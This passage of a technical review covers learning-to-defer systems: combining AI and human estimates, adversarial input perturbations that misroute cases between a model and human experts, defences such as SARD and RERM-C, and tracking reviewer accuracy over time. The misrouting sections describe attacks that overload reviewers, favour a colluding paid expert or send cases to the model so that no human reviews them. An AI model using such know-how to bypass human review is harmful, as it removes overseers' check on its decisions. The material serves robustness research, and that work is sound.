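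The same caution applies to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three older language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. The paper reports that error correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, so the shared outcomes probably don't account for all of the similarity. A person who wants a judgment with different errors may therefore gain little by switching to another company's model.

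AI forecasters have also improved since GPT-5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best systems are now about as accurate as the benchmark's expert forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' lead was about 20 points.

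In the Gaussian model, a person who knew that the AI was well calibrated and as accurate as they were could always gain from it unless the two estimates were identical. This is because calibration and equal accuracy make $\text{Cov}(\theta,M)$ equal to $\text{Var}(H)$, while $\text{Cov}(H,M)$ is smaller whenever the estimates differ. Equal accuracy on a benchmark is weaker evidence, since the AI may do worse on the person's own task.

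Byun and Wilder found that the relationship can change even between topics in the same field. They fitted weights for the two forecasts on all TESS topics except one, then tested them on the omitted topic. For experiments on immigration attitudes, the squared error was 0.00294, compared with 0.00047 for weights fitted on that topic. For several other topics, the error increased little or not at all. A person moving to a new topic can measure $\text{Cov}(H,M)$ again without knowing any outcomes, but the old evidence for $\delta$ may no longer hold.

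### Consulting a reviewer of uncertain quality

In deferral, the designer usually knows more about the model than about the reviewer. Byun and Wilder do not analyse this case, but their model treats the two estimates symmetrically, so exchanging them gives a condition for consulting a reviewer. They did not test this inference.

The designer first rescales the AI's estimate so that the best prediction from $M$ alone is $M$ itself. The baseline is now the AI alone, and the unknown quantity is the reviewer's covariance with the truth, which is at least $\delta_H$. Blending in the reviewer's estimate with a positive weight is certain to help if and only if

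$$\max\,\text{Cov}(H,M\mid\theta)<\delta_H\,\frac{\text{Var}(M\mid\theta)}{\text{Var}(M)},$$

or, in the simpler form, $\text{Cov}(H,M)<\delta_H$. The guaranteed gain is $(\delta_H-\text{Cov}(H,M))^2/\text{Var}(H)$.

Suppose the truth has a variance of 1 and the AI's estimate a variance of 0.8, so the AI's squared error is 0.2. The reviewer's estimates have a variance of 1, a covariance of 0.4 with the AI's and a covariance of at least 0.5 with the truth. Consulting the reviewer lowers the squared error by at least 0.01, or 5%. With a covariance of exactly 0.5 with the truth, the reviewer alone would have a squared error of 0.75 even after rescaling. A deferral rule would send such a reviewer a case only if it could identify cases on which the AI is worse, but a blend can still use the reviewer's estimate.

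A reviewer who knows facts missing from the records is especially useful for blending, because facts unrelated to the recorded data raise the reviewer's covariance with the truth but not with the AI. However, blending takes the reviewer's time on every case, not just the ones that would be deferred. If the time a review takes is worth more than the guaranteed gain, the designer can't justify the review by the guarantee alone.

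The exchange also weakens one of the model's assumptions. An AI can produce thousands of estimates cheaply, so we can reasonably treat their variance and their covariance with the person's estimates as known. Reviewers' estimates are expensive, and their variance and covariance may differ from one reviewer to the next. If $\text{Cov}(H,M)$ is uncertain too, the guarantee holds only if the lower bound on the reviewer's covariance with the truth exceeds the upper bound on their covariance with the AI. In the example, knowing only that $\text{Cov}(H,M)$ lies between 0.3 and 0.5 would remove the guarantee.

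## Perturbed inputs that send cases to the wrong decision-maker

A deferral rule can fail even if the designer knows exactly how accurate the reviewer is on every kind of case. The rule chooses who answers based on the input, so a slight alteration to the input may send the case to the wrong decision-maker. The uncertainty set here contains the altered versions of each input, and the designer wants a rule that chooses well for all of them.

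Two papers from one research group study this problem. *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) considers systems in which training changes only the router, which chooses who answers. *Adversarial Robustness in One-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to systems that train the model and the router together. Chains of AI models have a similar weakness. *Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that altered images can make a small model less confident, so that the system passes more queries than intended to a larger, more expensive model.

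### The norm ball

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. The norm ball around an input $x$ contains every input $x'$ within a distance $\gamma$ of it:

$$B_p(x,\gamma)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|_p\le\gamma\}.$$

$p$ determines how to measure distance. For $p=2$ it is ordinary straight-line distance, and for $p=\infty$ it is the largest change to any single number. For example, suppose an image has three pixels of brightness 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90, and $\gamma=0.03$. The altered image (0.23, 0.47, 0.90) is in the ball for $p=\infty$, because no pixel changes by more than 0.03. It is outside the ball for $p=2$, because the straight-line distance is about 0.042.

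For $p=\infty$, the ball is a box in which each pixel varies within its own interval. The image experiments in both papers use a limit of 8/255, so each colour value can change by up to about 3% of its range.

A small ball is meant to contain changes that people would not notice, but it leaves some out. Shifting an X-ray sideways by a few pixels changes many brightness values greatly, although the film looks the same. A router that is stable throughout the ball may still change its decision after such a shift.

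### Untargeted and targeted misrouting

In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to lower the team's accuracy by sending each case to any decision-maker likely to get it wrong. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to send cases to one particular decision-maker, whatever the effect on accuracy.

In the first X-ray example, the best rule defers only the subtle findings, and the team gets 92.5% of films right. If altered inputs reversed every deferral decision, the reviewer would read the clear and blurred films, the model would read the subtle ones, and team accuracy would fall to 86.8%, lower than either the reviewer or the model achieves alone. An attack that sent every film to the reviewer would lower accuracy only to 89.4%, but would give the reviewer five times as many films as the best rule does.

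Montreuil and colleagues describe an attacker working with one of the experts in a system that pays experts for each case. Sending more cases to that expert earns money for both of them, even if the answers stay good. An attacker might also send cases to an expert known to be weak, or to the model so that no human reviews them.

### Two-stage systems: a worst-case loss for the router

In a two-stage system, the model and the experts are fixed before router training begins. Let agent 0 be the model and agents 1 to $J$ the experts, and let $c_j$ be the penalty if agent $j$ answers, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The ordinary deferral loss is $c_{r(x)}$, the penalty for the agent the router $r$ picks for input $x$.

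The usual worst-case version of this loss is the highest cost of any agent that the router picks for some input in the ball. The costs depend only on the original input, because Montreuil and colleagues assume that the alteration changes the routing but not any agent's answer.

They replace this quantity with a larger one that is easier to analyse. They first rewrite the ordinary loss in terms of the agents that the router does not pick, and then allow a separate alteration $x'_j$ against each agent:

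$$\tilde\ell(r,x)=\sum_{j=0}^{J}\tau_j\max_{x'_j\in B_p(x,\gamma)}\mathbb{1}[r(x'_j)\ne j]\;-\;(J-1)\sum_{j=0}^{J}c_j,\qquad \tau_j=\sum_{i\ne j}c_i .$$

The loss can take only two kinds of value. If the router picks the same agent throughout the ball, the loss is that agent's cost. If its choice changes anywhere in the ball, every indicator equals 1, and the loss is the sum of all the agents' costs.

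For example, on a film with subtle findings, the model might err 25% of the time and the reviewer 12%. A router that always picks the reviewer for this film has an expected loss of 12%, and one that always picks the model has 25%. A router whose choice can change within the ball has an expected loss of 37%. Even an attacker who knew in advance which of the two would be wrong could cause an error only when at least one was, which happens 34% of the time if their errors are independent. The loss is higher than 34% because it counts twice the cases in which both are wrong.

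With more agents, the loss can overstate the danger even more. If the model is wrong and the router might switch between two experts who are both right, the loss is still 1, even though no alteration that sends the case to either expert can cause an error.

### SARD and its stability penalty

Minimizing this worst-case loss is NP-hard. A small change to the router usually leaves all of its decisions, and therefore the loss, exactly as they were, so gradient methods get no information about which way to go. SARD (smooth adversarial regularized deferral), the defence that Montreuil and colleagues propose, instead uses a smooth surrogate loss for each agent $j$:

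$$\Phi\!\left(\frac r\rho,x,j\right)+\nu\max_{x'_j\in B_p(x,\gamma)}\big\|\Delta_r(x'_j,j)-\Delta_r(x,j)\big\|_2 .$$

The first term is an ordinary surrogate loss, which is low when the router scores agent $j$ well above the others. The number $\rho$ sets how large that lead should be. $\Delta_r(x,j)$ lists agent $j$'s lead over each other agent, so the second term penalizes how much those leads can change within the ball. SARD weights each agent's loss by $\tau_j$, sums the weighted losses, averages over the training cases, and adds a standard penalty on large network weights.

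Suppose the router scores the reviewer 2.0 and the model 1.5, so the reviewer leads by 0.5. If no alteration in the ball changes the lead by more than 0.3, the reviewer still gets the film. If an alteration can reduce the lead by 0.8, the film may go to the model. Training with the penalty makes the scores less sensitive to small alterations.

This stability can reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. If two inputs are less than $2\gamma$ apart, the balls of radius $\gamma$ around them overlap. If the model is better on one input and the reviewer on the other, no router can pick the better party throughout both balls. Either the routing decision is unstable for at least one of the inputs, or one of them goes to the weaker party.

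### What the consistency theorem guarantees

Montreuil and colleagues prove their consistency theorem for an intermediate loss, which replaces each sudden jump with a ramp of width $\rho$. In simplified form, it states that

$$\text{excess worst-case loss}\;\le\;K\times\text{excess ramp loss}+\text{excess cost of the model},$$

where "excess" means the amount above the lowest achievable value and $K$ is a constant. If training brings the ramp loss down to its minimum, the router's worst-case loss is therefore also at its minimum, apart from any shortcomings of the fixed model. The theorem does not say how low that minimum is. If the best possible router gets only half of the altered inputs right, a perfectly trained one also gets half of them right.

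The simplified form leaves out a correction term for conflicts like the one between overlapping balls. This term can remain positive even if the router can be any function, because the conflict exists for every function, although Montreuil and colleagues state that the term vanishes in that case. When the term is positive, a low ramp loss guarantees less.

SARD also minimizes the smooth loss rather than the ramp loss. Suppose the model and the reviewer each err on 20% of films like this one. The smooth loss is lowest when the router gives both the same score. If their scores differ slightly and the order flips within the ball, the smooth loss is almost as low, but the worst-case loss is 40%. Choosing the same party throughout the ball would give 20%. Increasing $\nu$ does not solve this, because the penalty shrinks with the difference in scores.

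With four agents and $\rho=1$, the proof that the smooth loss is at least as large as the ramp loss requires a weight $\nu$ of about 1.7 or more, but the main image experiment used 0.01. The proof does not apply at that weight, so the penalty is a tuning parameter that discourages instability, and the support for SARD comes from the experiments.

### Results for two-stage systems

Montreuil and colleagues tested SARD with three simulated experts on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The first expert is right 94% of the time on 58 categories, the second on 47 and the third on 5, and each guesses at random on the rest. The table gives the percentage of photographs that the team classified correctly, and the last column gives the targeted agent's accuracy when it answers everything.

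| Inputs | Ordinary router | SARD | Targeted agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 72.8 | 67.0 | – |
| Untargeted attack | 17.2 | 49.8 | – |
| Targeted at the model | 61.1 | 64.8 | 61.0 |
| Targeted at expert 1 | 54.4 | 62.4 | 53.9 |
| Targeted at expert 2 | 45.4 | 62.1 | 45.1 |
| Targeted at expert 3 | 13.4 | 64.8 | 5.8 |

The ordinary router is barely robust to these attacks. When the attack targets the model or either of the first two experts, the team is about as accurate as that agent alone, which suggests that the router sent nearly every photograph to that agent. SARD is 5.8 points less accurate than the ordinary router on clean inputs, but 32.6 points more accurate under the untargeted attack and 51.4 points more accurate when the attack targets the weak third expert.

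A fairer test of SARD is to compare it with a system that never defers. Because the experiment assumes that alterations don't change anyone's answers, the model alone would be right on 61.0% of photographs under every attack. On unaltered photographs, deferral adds 11.8 points with the ordinary router and 6.0 with SARD, so SARD loses about half of the benefit. Under the untargeted attack, SARD is 11.2 points worse than the model alone. A designer who cared only about worst-case accuracy would not defer at all here, and for anyone else the choice depends on how often attacks occur.

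SARD compares better on the other two datasets. For California house prices, each of three experts had learned from a different part of the state. Both routers had a root mean square error (RMSE) of 0.17 on unaltered data. The untargeted attack raised the ordinary router's error to 0.29, and an attack targeting the expert for northern California raised it to 0.41. SARD's error never exceeded 0.18, well below the 0.27 of the model alone. The right expert for a house depends largely on its latitude, so a small alteration should matter mainly near the regional borders. This may be why SARD's stability did not reduce its accuracy.

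On Pascal VOC, a benchmark for finding objects in photographs, one expert had trained on animals and the other on vehicles. The measure is mean average precision, where higher is better.

| Inputs | Ordinary router | SARD |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 44.4 | 43.9 |
| Untargeted attack | 9.7 | 39.0 |
| Targeted at the animal expert | 17.4 | 39.7 |
| Targeted at the vehicle expert | 20.4 | 39.5 |

The model alone scores 39.5. SARD therefore keeps most of the benefit of deferral on unaltered photographs and performs about as well as the model alone under attack. The ordinary router's 9.7 is lower than either expert's score alone (17.2 and 20.0), as one would expect if the attack sends animal photographs to the vehicle expert and vehicle photographs to the animal expert.

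### One-stage systems: the model's answers can change too

In a one-stage system, a single network has one output for each of $K$ labels and one for each of $J$ experts, as in Mozannar and Sontag's method, and the highest score decides. An alteration can send a case to the wrong expert, but it can also make the system answer with the wrong label. Montreuil and colleagues define an outcome-wise loss that covers both:

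$$\tilde\ell(h,x)=\sum_{j=1}^{K+J}\mu_j\max_{x'_j\in B_p(x,\gamma)}\mathbb{1}[h(x'_j)=j].$$

Here $h(x')$ is the outcome the network picks, and $\mu_j$ is the cost of outcome $j$. A wrong label costs 1, and deferring to an expert costs a consultation fee plus a charge if the expert is wrong. The loss sums the costs of all outcomes that some alteration in the ball can produce.

The usual adversarial loss allows only one alteration, so it equals the highest of these costs. The outcome-wise loss is their sum, and because no cost is negative, it is an upper bound on the usual loss. For example, if alterations can produce three different wrong labels, the usual loss is 1 and the outcome-wise loss is 3.

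A low upper bound guarantees a low loss, but minimizing the bound can select a different system than minimizing the loss itself. Suppose two experts err on the same 10% of similar cases, and the model errs on 15%. Ignoring fees, a system that might switch between the two experts has a usual worst-case loss of 10% and an outcome-wise loss of 20%. A system that always uses the model's answer has a loss of 15% on both measures. Minimizing the outcome-wise loss therefore selects the model, although either expert is more accurate.

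Minimizing the outcome-wise loss is again NP-hard. RERM-C, the defence for classification, uses the same type of smooth surrogate and stability penalty as SARD, applied to all $K+J$ outcomes. RERM-R handles regression, where the system predicts a number and the router is a separate function. It also scores the predictor by its largest error anywhere in the ball, because altering the input can change the predicted number as well as the routing.

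The consistency theorems for these methods have the same general form and the same limits as the one for two-stage systems. The classification theorem is also less well supported. Its central lemma comes from the two-stage analysis, where the proof uses the ramp, but Montreuil and colleagues replace the ramp with an exponential. With the logistic loss used in their experiments, the example of two equally accurate parties contradicts the theorem itself, because a tiny, unstable lead brings the surrogate close to its minimum but makes the worst-case loss twice the lowest possible.

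### Training cost

The defences take much longer to train because each step includes a search for the worst alteration against every outcome. Montreuil and colleagues calculate that one pass over $n$ training cases costs

$$n\,\big(1+(K+J)\,T\big)\,(C_{\text{fwd}}+C_{\text{bwd}}),$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in each search, and $C_{\text{fwd}}$ and $C_{\text{bwd}}$ are the costs of running the network forwards and backwards once. Ordinary training costs $n(C_{\text{fwd}}+C_{\text{bwd}})$. With ten labels, three experts and ten search steps, a pass is thus 131 times as expensive. Memory use hardly increases.

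In a two-stage system, the number of searches depends on the number of agents, not the number of labels. For the CIFAR-100 experiment, which used four agents and 40 steps, the same calculation gives a factor of 161. SARD also made 1,500 passes over the data, compared with 500 for the ordinary router. A one-stage system for the same task would need 103 searches per photograph instead of four, so one-stage systems become impractical much sooner as the number of labels grows.

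### Results for one-stage systems

Montreuil and colleagues tested RERM-C on CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten categories) and DermaMNIST (skin images with seven diagnoses). The CIFAR-10 experts are three neural networks, each trained on part of the data and right on 36% to 39% of all photographs. The DermaMNIST experts are simulated, and each is right 85% of the time on three diagnoses and guesses on the others. The targeted attack aims at an outcome chosen at random. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

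| Data and method | Unaltered | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 82.67 | 27.47 | 19.80 |
| CIFAR-10, RERM-C | 75.60 | 52.00 | 68.67 |
| DermaMNIST, ordinary training | 83.39 | 30.82 | 27.08 |
| DermaMNIST, RERM-C | 81.80 | 71.12 | 80.65 |

The ordinary system is again easy to attack. If the targeted attack on CIFAR-10 always produced its randomly chosen outcome, about 16% of the answers would be right, not far below the 19.80% in the table. With RERM-C, the attack mostly fails.

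According to the abstract, the methods preserve clean performance. This is fair for DermaMNIST, where the loss is 1.6 points, but on CIFAR-10 the loss is 7.1 points.

The best DermaMNIST expert is right on 71.72% of all images, and the worst-case loss assumes that alterations do not affect this. Always deferring to that expert would therefore match RERM-C under the untargeted attack, but it would be about ten points worse on unaltered images and would incur a fee every time. On CIFAR-10, the best expert reaches only 38.54%, so RERM-C's 52.00% is better than any single expert's accuracy.

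RERM-R shows a similar pattern. On crime data from American communities, it raised the RMSE on unaltered inputs from 9.96 to 12.09, an increase of 21%, but lowered the RMSE from 18.08 to 12.13 under the untargeted attack and from 56.74 to 19.67 under the targeted one. On insurance customer data, it raised the RMSE on unaltered inputs only from 7.02 to 7.39, and lowered the RMSE from 11.61 to 7.41 under the untargeted attack and from 8.31 to 7.40 under the targeted one.

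### How close the tests come to the worst case

The attacks in both papers search for a harmful alteration and may miss the most harmful one. The untargeted attack missed it on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 and DermaMNIST, where a targeted attack reduced the ordinary system's accuracy further. An untargeted attack may use any alteration in the ball, including those a targeted attack finds, so a perfect untargeted search would do at least as much damage. The accuracies under attack are therefore upper limits on the true worst-case accuracy, including for the protected systems.

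The reported values of the outcome-wise loss have the same problem. For the ordinary system on CIFAR-10, Montreuil and colleagues report 0.75. The targeted attack caused errors on 80.2% of photographs, so if an expert's error counts as much as a wrong label, the true value must be at least 0.80.

Neither paper provides a certified bound, which would prove for a given input that no alteration in the ball can change the decision. Training also uses the same kind of search as the tests, so a different search might find weaknesses that training did not remove. In one respect the tests are harsher than reality, because the untargeted attacker knows both the correct answer and what each expert would say, which few real attackers would know.

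Both papers compare their defences only with unprotected systems. Montreuil and colleagues treat adapting standard adversarial training, which trains a classifier on altered inputs, as outside the scope of their work. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement requires the special deferral losses and how much would come from any training on altered inputs.

No independent group appears to have re-tested either defence. The thesis summary *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, 2026) lists ongoing work on language models, changing experts and partial deferral, but none on certified bounds or trials with human reviewers.

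Detecting altered inputs is an alternative to making the router stable. *RerouteGuard* (2026) presents a detector for systems that route queries among language models. In the paper's tests, the detector caught almost all attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of normal queries. If a deferral system sent every flagged input to a human, an attacker could still overload the reviewers by triggering the detector.

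### Human reviewers and unknown accuracy

The assumption that alterations leave the experts' answers unchanged is plausible if the reviewer sees the original, such as a film from the hospital's archive, and only the system receives the altered copy. It is less plausible if both see the same file. *Position* (2025), a paper on human factors in attacks on human-AI systems, cites research that found subtle image manipulations can influence both people and machines. The assumption is weakest for experts that are neural networks, like those in the CIFAR-10 and Pascal VOC experiments, because small alterations can mislead them as well as the router.

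Unlike a simulated expert, human reviewers under attack might also notice an unusual run of cases and report it, or become less accurate because of the extra work. The experiments give no evidence about either response, because the simulated expert's accuracy does not depend on the number of cases.

SARD and RERM-C also assume that the experts' recorded answers reliably predict their future accuracy. If a reviewer has become less accurate than the model on the deferred cases, even a perfectly stable router still sends those cases to the reviewer.

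When the set of possible reviewer accuracies is a box, the worst-case reviewer is at the lower bound on every group, even if inputs are perturbed. In principle, a designer can therefore guard against both uncertain accuracy and perturbed inputs by replacing the recorded accuracies with these lower bounds and then training the router to be stable. Neither paper tests this combination.

With a list of reviewers, a rule that guards against the worst reviewer can also guard against the worst alterations. In the example of reviewers A and B, who have opposite strengths, alterations that reversed every routing decision would lower the score of the rule tailored to A from 87.5% to 75%, even with A on duty. The maximin rule for the list would still score 82.5%, because it defers every case regardless of the input.

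## Updating the estimate of the reviewer during deployment

The rules so far cover how to treat a reviewer of uncertain accuracy before deployment. Once the system is in use, it also collects evidence about the reviewer, so a designer can start with a wide range of plausible error profiles and narrow it as the evidence comes in. This works better when evidence arrives quickly and the reviewer doesn't change in the meantime.

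### Following one reviewer through a session

Mou and colleagues call their method expert-drift-adapted learning to defer (EDA-L2D). They assume that the task stays the same while the reviewer's accuracy changes with $t$, the position of a case in the working session. The best rule then defers input $x$ at step $t$ exactly when

$$P_t(\text{reviewer is right}\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_y P(Y=y\mid x).$$

Only the reviewer's accuracy changes over time, so tracking it can help only if it crosses the model's accuracy on some inputs during the session. If fatigue lowers a reviewer's accuracy from 95% to 90% and the model is right 80% of the time on every input, the best rule defers throughout.

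The main version of EDA-L2D uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one case to the next. It handles each case in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the input into a list of features.
2. The network combines these features with its memory of the session and with the reviewer's last known result, right or wrong.
3. It computes a score for deferring, and the system defers if this score is at least as high as the best label's score.
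4. If the reviewer answers and someone verifies the answer, the result feeds into the next case. If the model answers, the last known result stays in place.

A simpler per-step version without memory learns a separate deferral score for each position in the session and does not use the reviewer's results during deployment.

### Simulated drift in three tasks

For image classification, Mou and colleagues used CIFAR-10 photographs and accuracy curves from three crowd workers who had each labelled 200 of them. Worker 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply. Worker 1004 had a brief lapse and recovered, and worker 54 declined in the second half. The simulated reviewer follows one of these curves, compressed to 50 steps. At any given step, it is equally accurate on every photograph. The fixed rule in the table is an ordinary learning-to-defer system trained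 on all steps together. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Deferral rule | Worker 454 | Worker 1004 | Worker 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 90.38 | 91.51 | 93.93 |
| Per-step version | 93.83 | 93.52 | 94.86 |
| Recurrent network | 93.70 | 93.66 | 94.84 |
| Recurrent network, results arrive every 10 steps | 93.49 | 93.64 | 94.84 |
| Recurrent network, no results | 93.34 | 93.62 | 94.80 |

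The network keeps nearly all of its advantage even without feedback on whether the reviewer was right. Most of the gain therefore comes from patterns learned in training of how reviewers' accuracy changes over a session, such as worker 454 becoming less accurate late in the session.

An accuracy curve estimated in advance helps only if the worker's next session follows it. When Mou and colleagues replayed the three workers' real answers, the network beat the fixed rule by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last figure is within the margin of error. But they had computed the accuracy curves from these same answers, so the replay doesn't show whether worker 454's accuracy would drop at the same point on another day. The three workers are also unusual, being among only 18 of 2,571 who lost more than ten points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their session.

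For diagnosis, the simulated reviewer read chest X-rays over a working week. Its accuracy followed a pattern from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, whose drafts needed more correction as the day went on. Mou and colleagues first scaled this pattern to the accuracies of real radiologists, between 69.5% and 88.5%, and found the variation too small to change any deferral decision. They therefore amplified it until accuracy swung between about 50% and 100%, and call the result a stress test.

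The network raised the average AUROC, the chance that a film with a given finding gets a higher score than a film without it, from 0.792 to 0.836 for general radiology and from 0.774 to 0.806 for the emergency department when the drift was amplified. The need for amplification suggests that tracking ordinary fatigue may bring little benefit.

The hate speech detection experiments used simulated changes in reviewer accuracy. Each session had ten tweets, and the model alone classified about 88% of tweets correctly. The network raised team accuracy from 90.70% to 92.05% with a reviewer whose accuracy fell steadily from 100% to 55%, from 91.14% to 92.48% with one who warmed up briefly and then tired, and from 93.03% to 93.90% with one who started at 65% accuracy and improved with practice.

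### Irregular shifts

Mou and colleagues also changed the simulated CIFAR-10 reviewers after training. In one test, the reviewers' accuracy dropped by 15 points for five steps and then recovered. During the drop, the network's lead over the fixed rule shrank from 2.15 to 0.74 points for worker 1004 and from 0.90 to 0.15 for worker 54. Feedback helped more during the drop, adding 0.39 points for worker 1004, compared with 0.03 without a drop.

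Another test extended the session by ten steps and shifted the reviewer's accuracy by up to ten points in either direction. The network stayed well ahead of the fixed rule for worker 454, but it fell 1.58 points behind for worker 54 when accuracy dropped by ten points, and 0.52 points behind for worker 1004 when accuracy rose by ten points. The per-step version, which reused its last deferral score, beat the fixed rule in all 15 combinations of worker and shift. So the network, despite its access to feedback, was not the safer choice outside its training conditions.

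### A new reviewer after a few examples

EDA-L2D needs training data on the reviewer who will be on duty. The Oxford researchers who wrote *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer* developed a method, EA-L2D, for reviewers whom the system has never met. The new reviewer first answers some example cases with known labels. For each class $k$, such as a diagnosis, the method counts the examples $n_k$ and the correct answers $t_k$. If every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at the start, Bayes' rule gives the reviewer's accuracy $\theta_k$ the distribution

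$$\theta_k\sim\text{Beta}(1+t_k,\;1+n_k-t_k),\qquad \text{with mean}\;\frac{1+t_k}{2+n_k}.$$

For a reviewer who recognizes four of five pneumonia cases, the mean is 71%, and a 95% interval runs from 36% to 96%. With 40 of 50, the mean is 79% and the interval runs from about 67% to 89%.

A trained network then compares the model's output with the mean and variance for the relevant classes. As a simplified illustration, suppose the model gives a film a 60% chance of showing pneumonia and a 40% chance of being healthy, and the reviewer's estimated accuracy is 71% on pneumonia films and 90% on healthy ones. The reviewer should be right with probability $0.6\times0.71+0.4\times0.90$, or about 79%, so deferring is better than accepting the model's diagnosis, which has a 60% chance of being right.

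A hospital that knows more about the reviewer can start from a different distribution. For a specialist, it might choose Beta(18, 2), which has a mean of 90%. Four correct answers out of five then give an estimate of 88% instead of 71%. If the specialist is no better than others, five examples are too few to correct the estimate.

The earlier method of Tailor and colleagues compresses a new reviewer's examples into an abstract vector. The Oxford researchers found that this can overfit to the kinds of reviewer seen in training. Their own network learns only how to compare the two parties' figures, so it matters less which classes a reviewer is good at. They tested it on images of skin lesions, blood cells, retinas and liver tumours. It did as well as earlier methods or better with familiar kinds of reviewer, and improved on them by up to 28% with unfamiliar kinds. That percentage is relative,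 so a rise from 50% to 64% would count as 28%.

The summary can miss differences within a class. For example, a reviewer who recognizes pneumonia on clear films but not on blurred ones gets a single figure for both. The counts also don't account for changes in the reviewer's accuracy over time.

A cautious designer can use the same distribution for a worst-case rule by taking the lower end of the interval as the lower bound on the reviewer's accuracy. After five examples, this bound is only 36%, and the maximin rule would hardly ever defer. With more answers, the interval narrows and the rule can defer more often.

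### Learning while reviewers come and go

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that learns only from the cases it handles. For each case, the system receives the input and the list of available experts, then picks a label or an expert. The only feedback is whether that choice was right. It doesn't include the correct label when the system's own label was wrong, or what the other experts would have answered.

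The system gives every label and every expert a score that is linear in the input, and usually picks the option with the highest score. On case $t$, it instead picks at random with probability $\min\{1/2,\,t^{-1/3}\}$, because it would otherwise learn nothing about options with low scores. About 150 of the first 1,000 choices are random, and some of these are random labels, which in a hospital would mean random diagnoses. Randomizing only whether a case goes to the reviewer, as in the random deferral discussed earlier, would be more acceptable, but the published bound does not cover that version.

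Regret has a different meaning here. It is the system's total cost over $T$ cases minus the total cost of the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight. Dang and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most of order

$$(B\,N^{3/2}\rho+1)\,T^{2/3},$$

where $N$ is the number of labels and experts together, $B$ limits the size of the rule's weights and $\rho$ the size of the inputs. The average regret per case therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly, since a tenfold reduction takes a thousand times as many cases. With two labels, three experts, $B=5$, $\rho$ close to 1 and a hidden constant of 1, the bound on average regret stays above 100% for the first 180,000 cases. It guarantees that the system learns eventually, and says little about the first months of use.

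The proof also assumes that a single linear rule minimizes the surrogate loss on every case, which is a strong condition if reviewers change. Dang and colleagues derive a faster rate, of order $\sqrt T$, for cases in which one option has nearly all of the total score. In this calculation, a label's score is its probability and an expert's score is one minus their expected cost. The labels' scores add up to 1, so no expert can have more than half of the total. The faster rate therefore applies only when the input almost determines the label and every available expert is almost always wrong or too expensive, which makes deferral pointless.

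If the system identifies each expert separately, the bound still holds when some are absent. The best fixed rule has its own scores for each expert and uses whoever is on duty, and the system's average loss approaches that rule's. The bound guarantees much less if one person replaces another without the system being told. Suppose the model is right on 80% of cases, and a reviewer who is right on 95% is replaced halfway through by one who is right on 60%. The best fixed rule never defers and scores 80%, so a system can have zero regret and still miss the 87.5% that a rule that changed at the right moment would score.

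The most demanding experiment used 100,000 news articles on four topics. Each of three simulated experts knew two topics and guessed on the others. Their expertise gradually shifted to different topics, and their availability varied at random. Accuracy rose over the run, and the experts the system consulted were mostly right. This shows that the system can follow slow changes, but Dang and colleagues did not compare it with a rule that was trained once and never updated.

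In a test on CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise, where the experts stayed the same, the system reached 65.2% accuracy, compared with 61.5% for a rule that deferred to a random expert when the model was unsure. It did this by deferring about 95% of the photographs, against 55% for the simpler rule, so it would need far more of the experts' time.

### Averaging over a known population

A designer who knows how reviewers vary can also optimize for the average across reviewers without identifying the individual. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) does this for a system in which the AI advises and the person decides. In its model, people consider advice only if their confidence in their own answer is at or below a threshold. The threshold varies between people and over time, but the designer knows its distribution $F_T$.

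Training then gives each example a weight equal to the probability that the person would be open to advice on it. If $C_i$ is the person's confidence on example $i$, this weight is

$$w_i=1-F_T(C_i).$$

If thresholds are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, an example with confidence 0.65 gets a weight of 0.75, and one with confidence above 0.8 gets no weight. The AI therefore focuses on examples where its advice is likely to matter. A second AI is trained with the opposite weights to agree with people where they are confident, because Amin and colleagues assume that such agreement builds trust.

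They tested the pair of AIs on photographs of dog breeds and everyday objects, with simulated decisions based on data from real annotators. Switching between the two AIs gave a team accuracy of 75.1%, compared with 69.1% for an ordinary AI and 70.9% for a single AI trained for the team's accuracy. At least part of this gain comes from using two specialized models, so the result doesn't isolate the value of averaging. The distribution also describes only when people take advice, not how accurate they are.

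For deferral, the counterpart is the best average under a prior that weights each reviewer's accuracies by how often that reviewer is on duty. A Bayesian method can also start from this prior when estimating a new reviewer's accuracies.

### Comparison with a worst-case rule

Neither Mou and colleagues nor Dang and colleagues compared their methods with a worst-case rule. Their experiments, and those for the other two methods, also cover only some of the situations in which such a rule should be most useful:

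| Method | New reviewer with few known cases | Abrupt, lasting replacement | Late outcomes | Outcomes only for deferred cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDA-L2D | No | No | Yes, up to 10 steps | Yes |
| EA-L2D | Yes | No | No | No |
| Online deferral with varying experts | No | No, only gradual change | No | Yes |
| Averaging over thresholds | No | No | No | No |

The earlier example of reviewers A and B can show what to expect in the untested situations. The model is right on 80% of both groups. A is right on 95% of group 1 and 70% of group 2, while B is right on 70% of group 1 and 95% of group 2. Deferring every case guarantees 82.5% accuracy with either reviewer, while a rule tailored to one reviewer scores 87.5% with that reviewer and 75% with the other.

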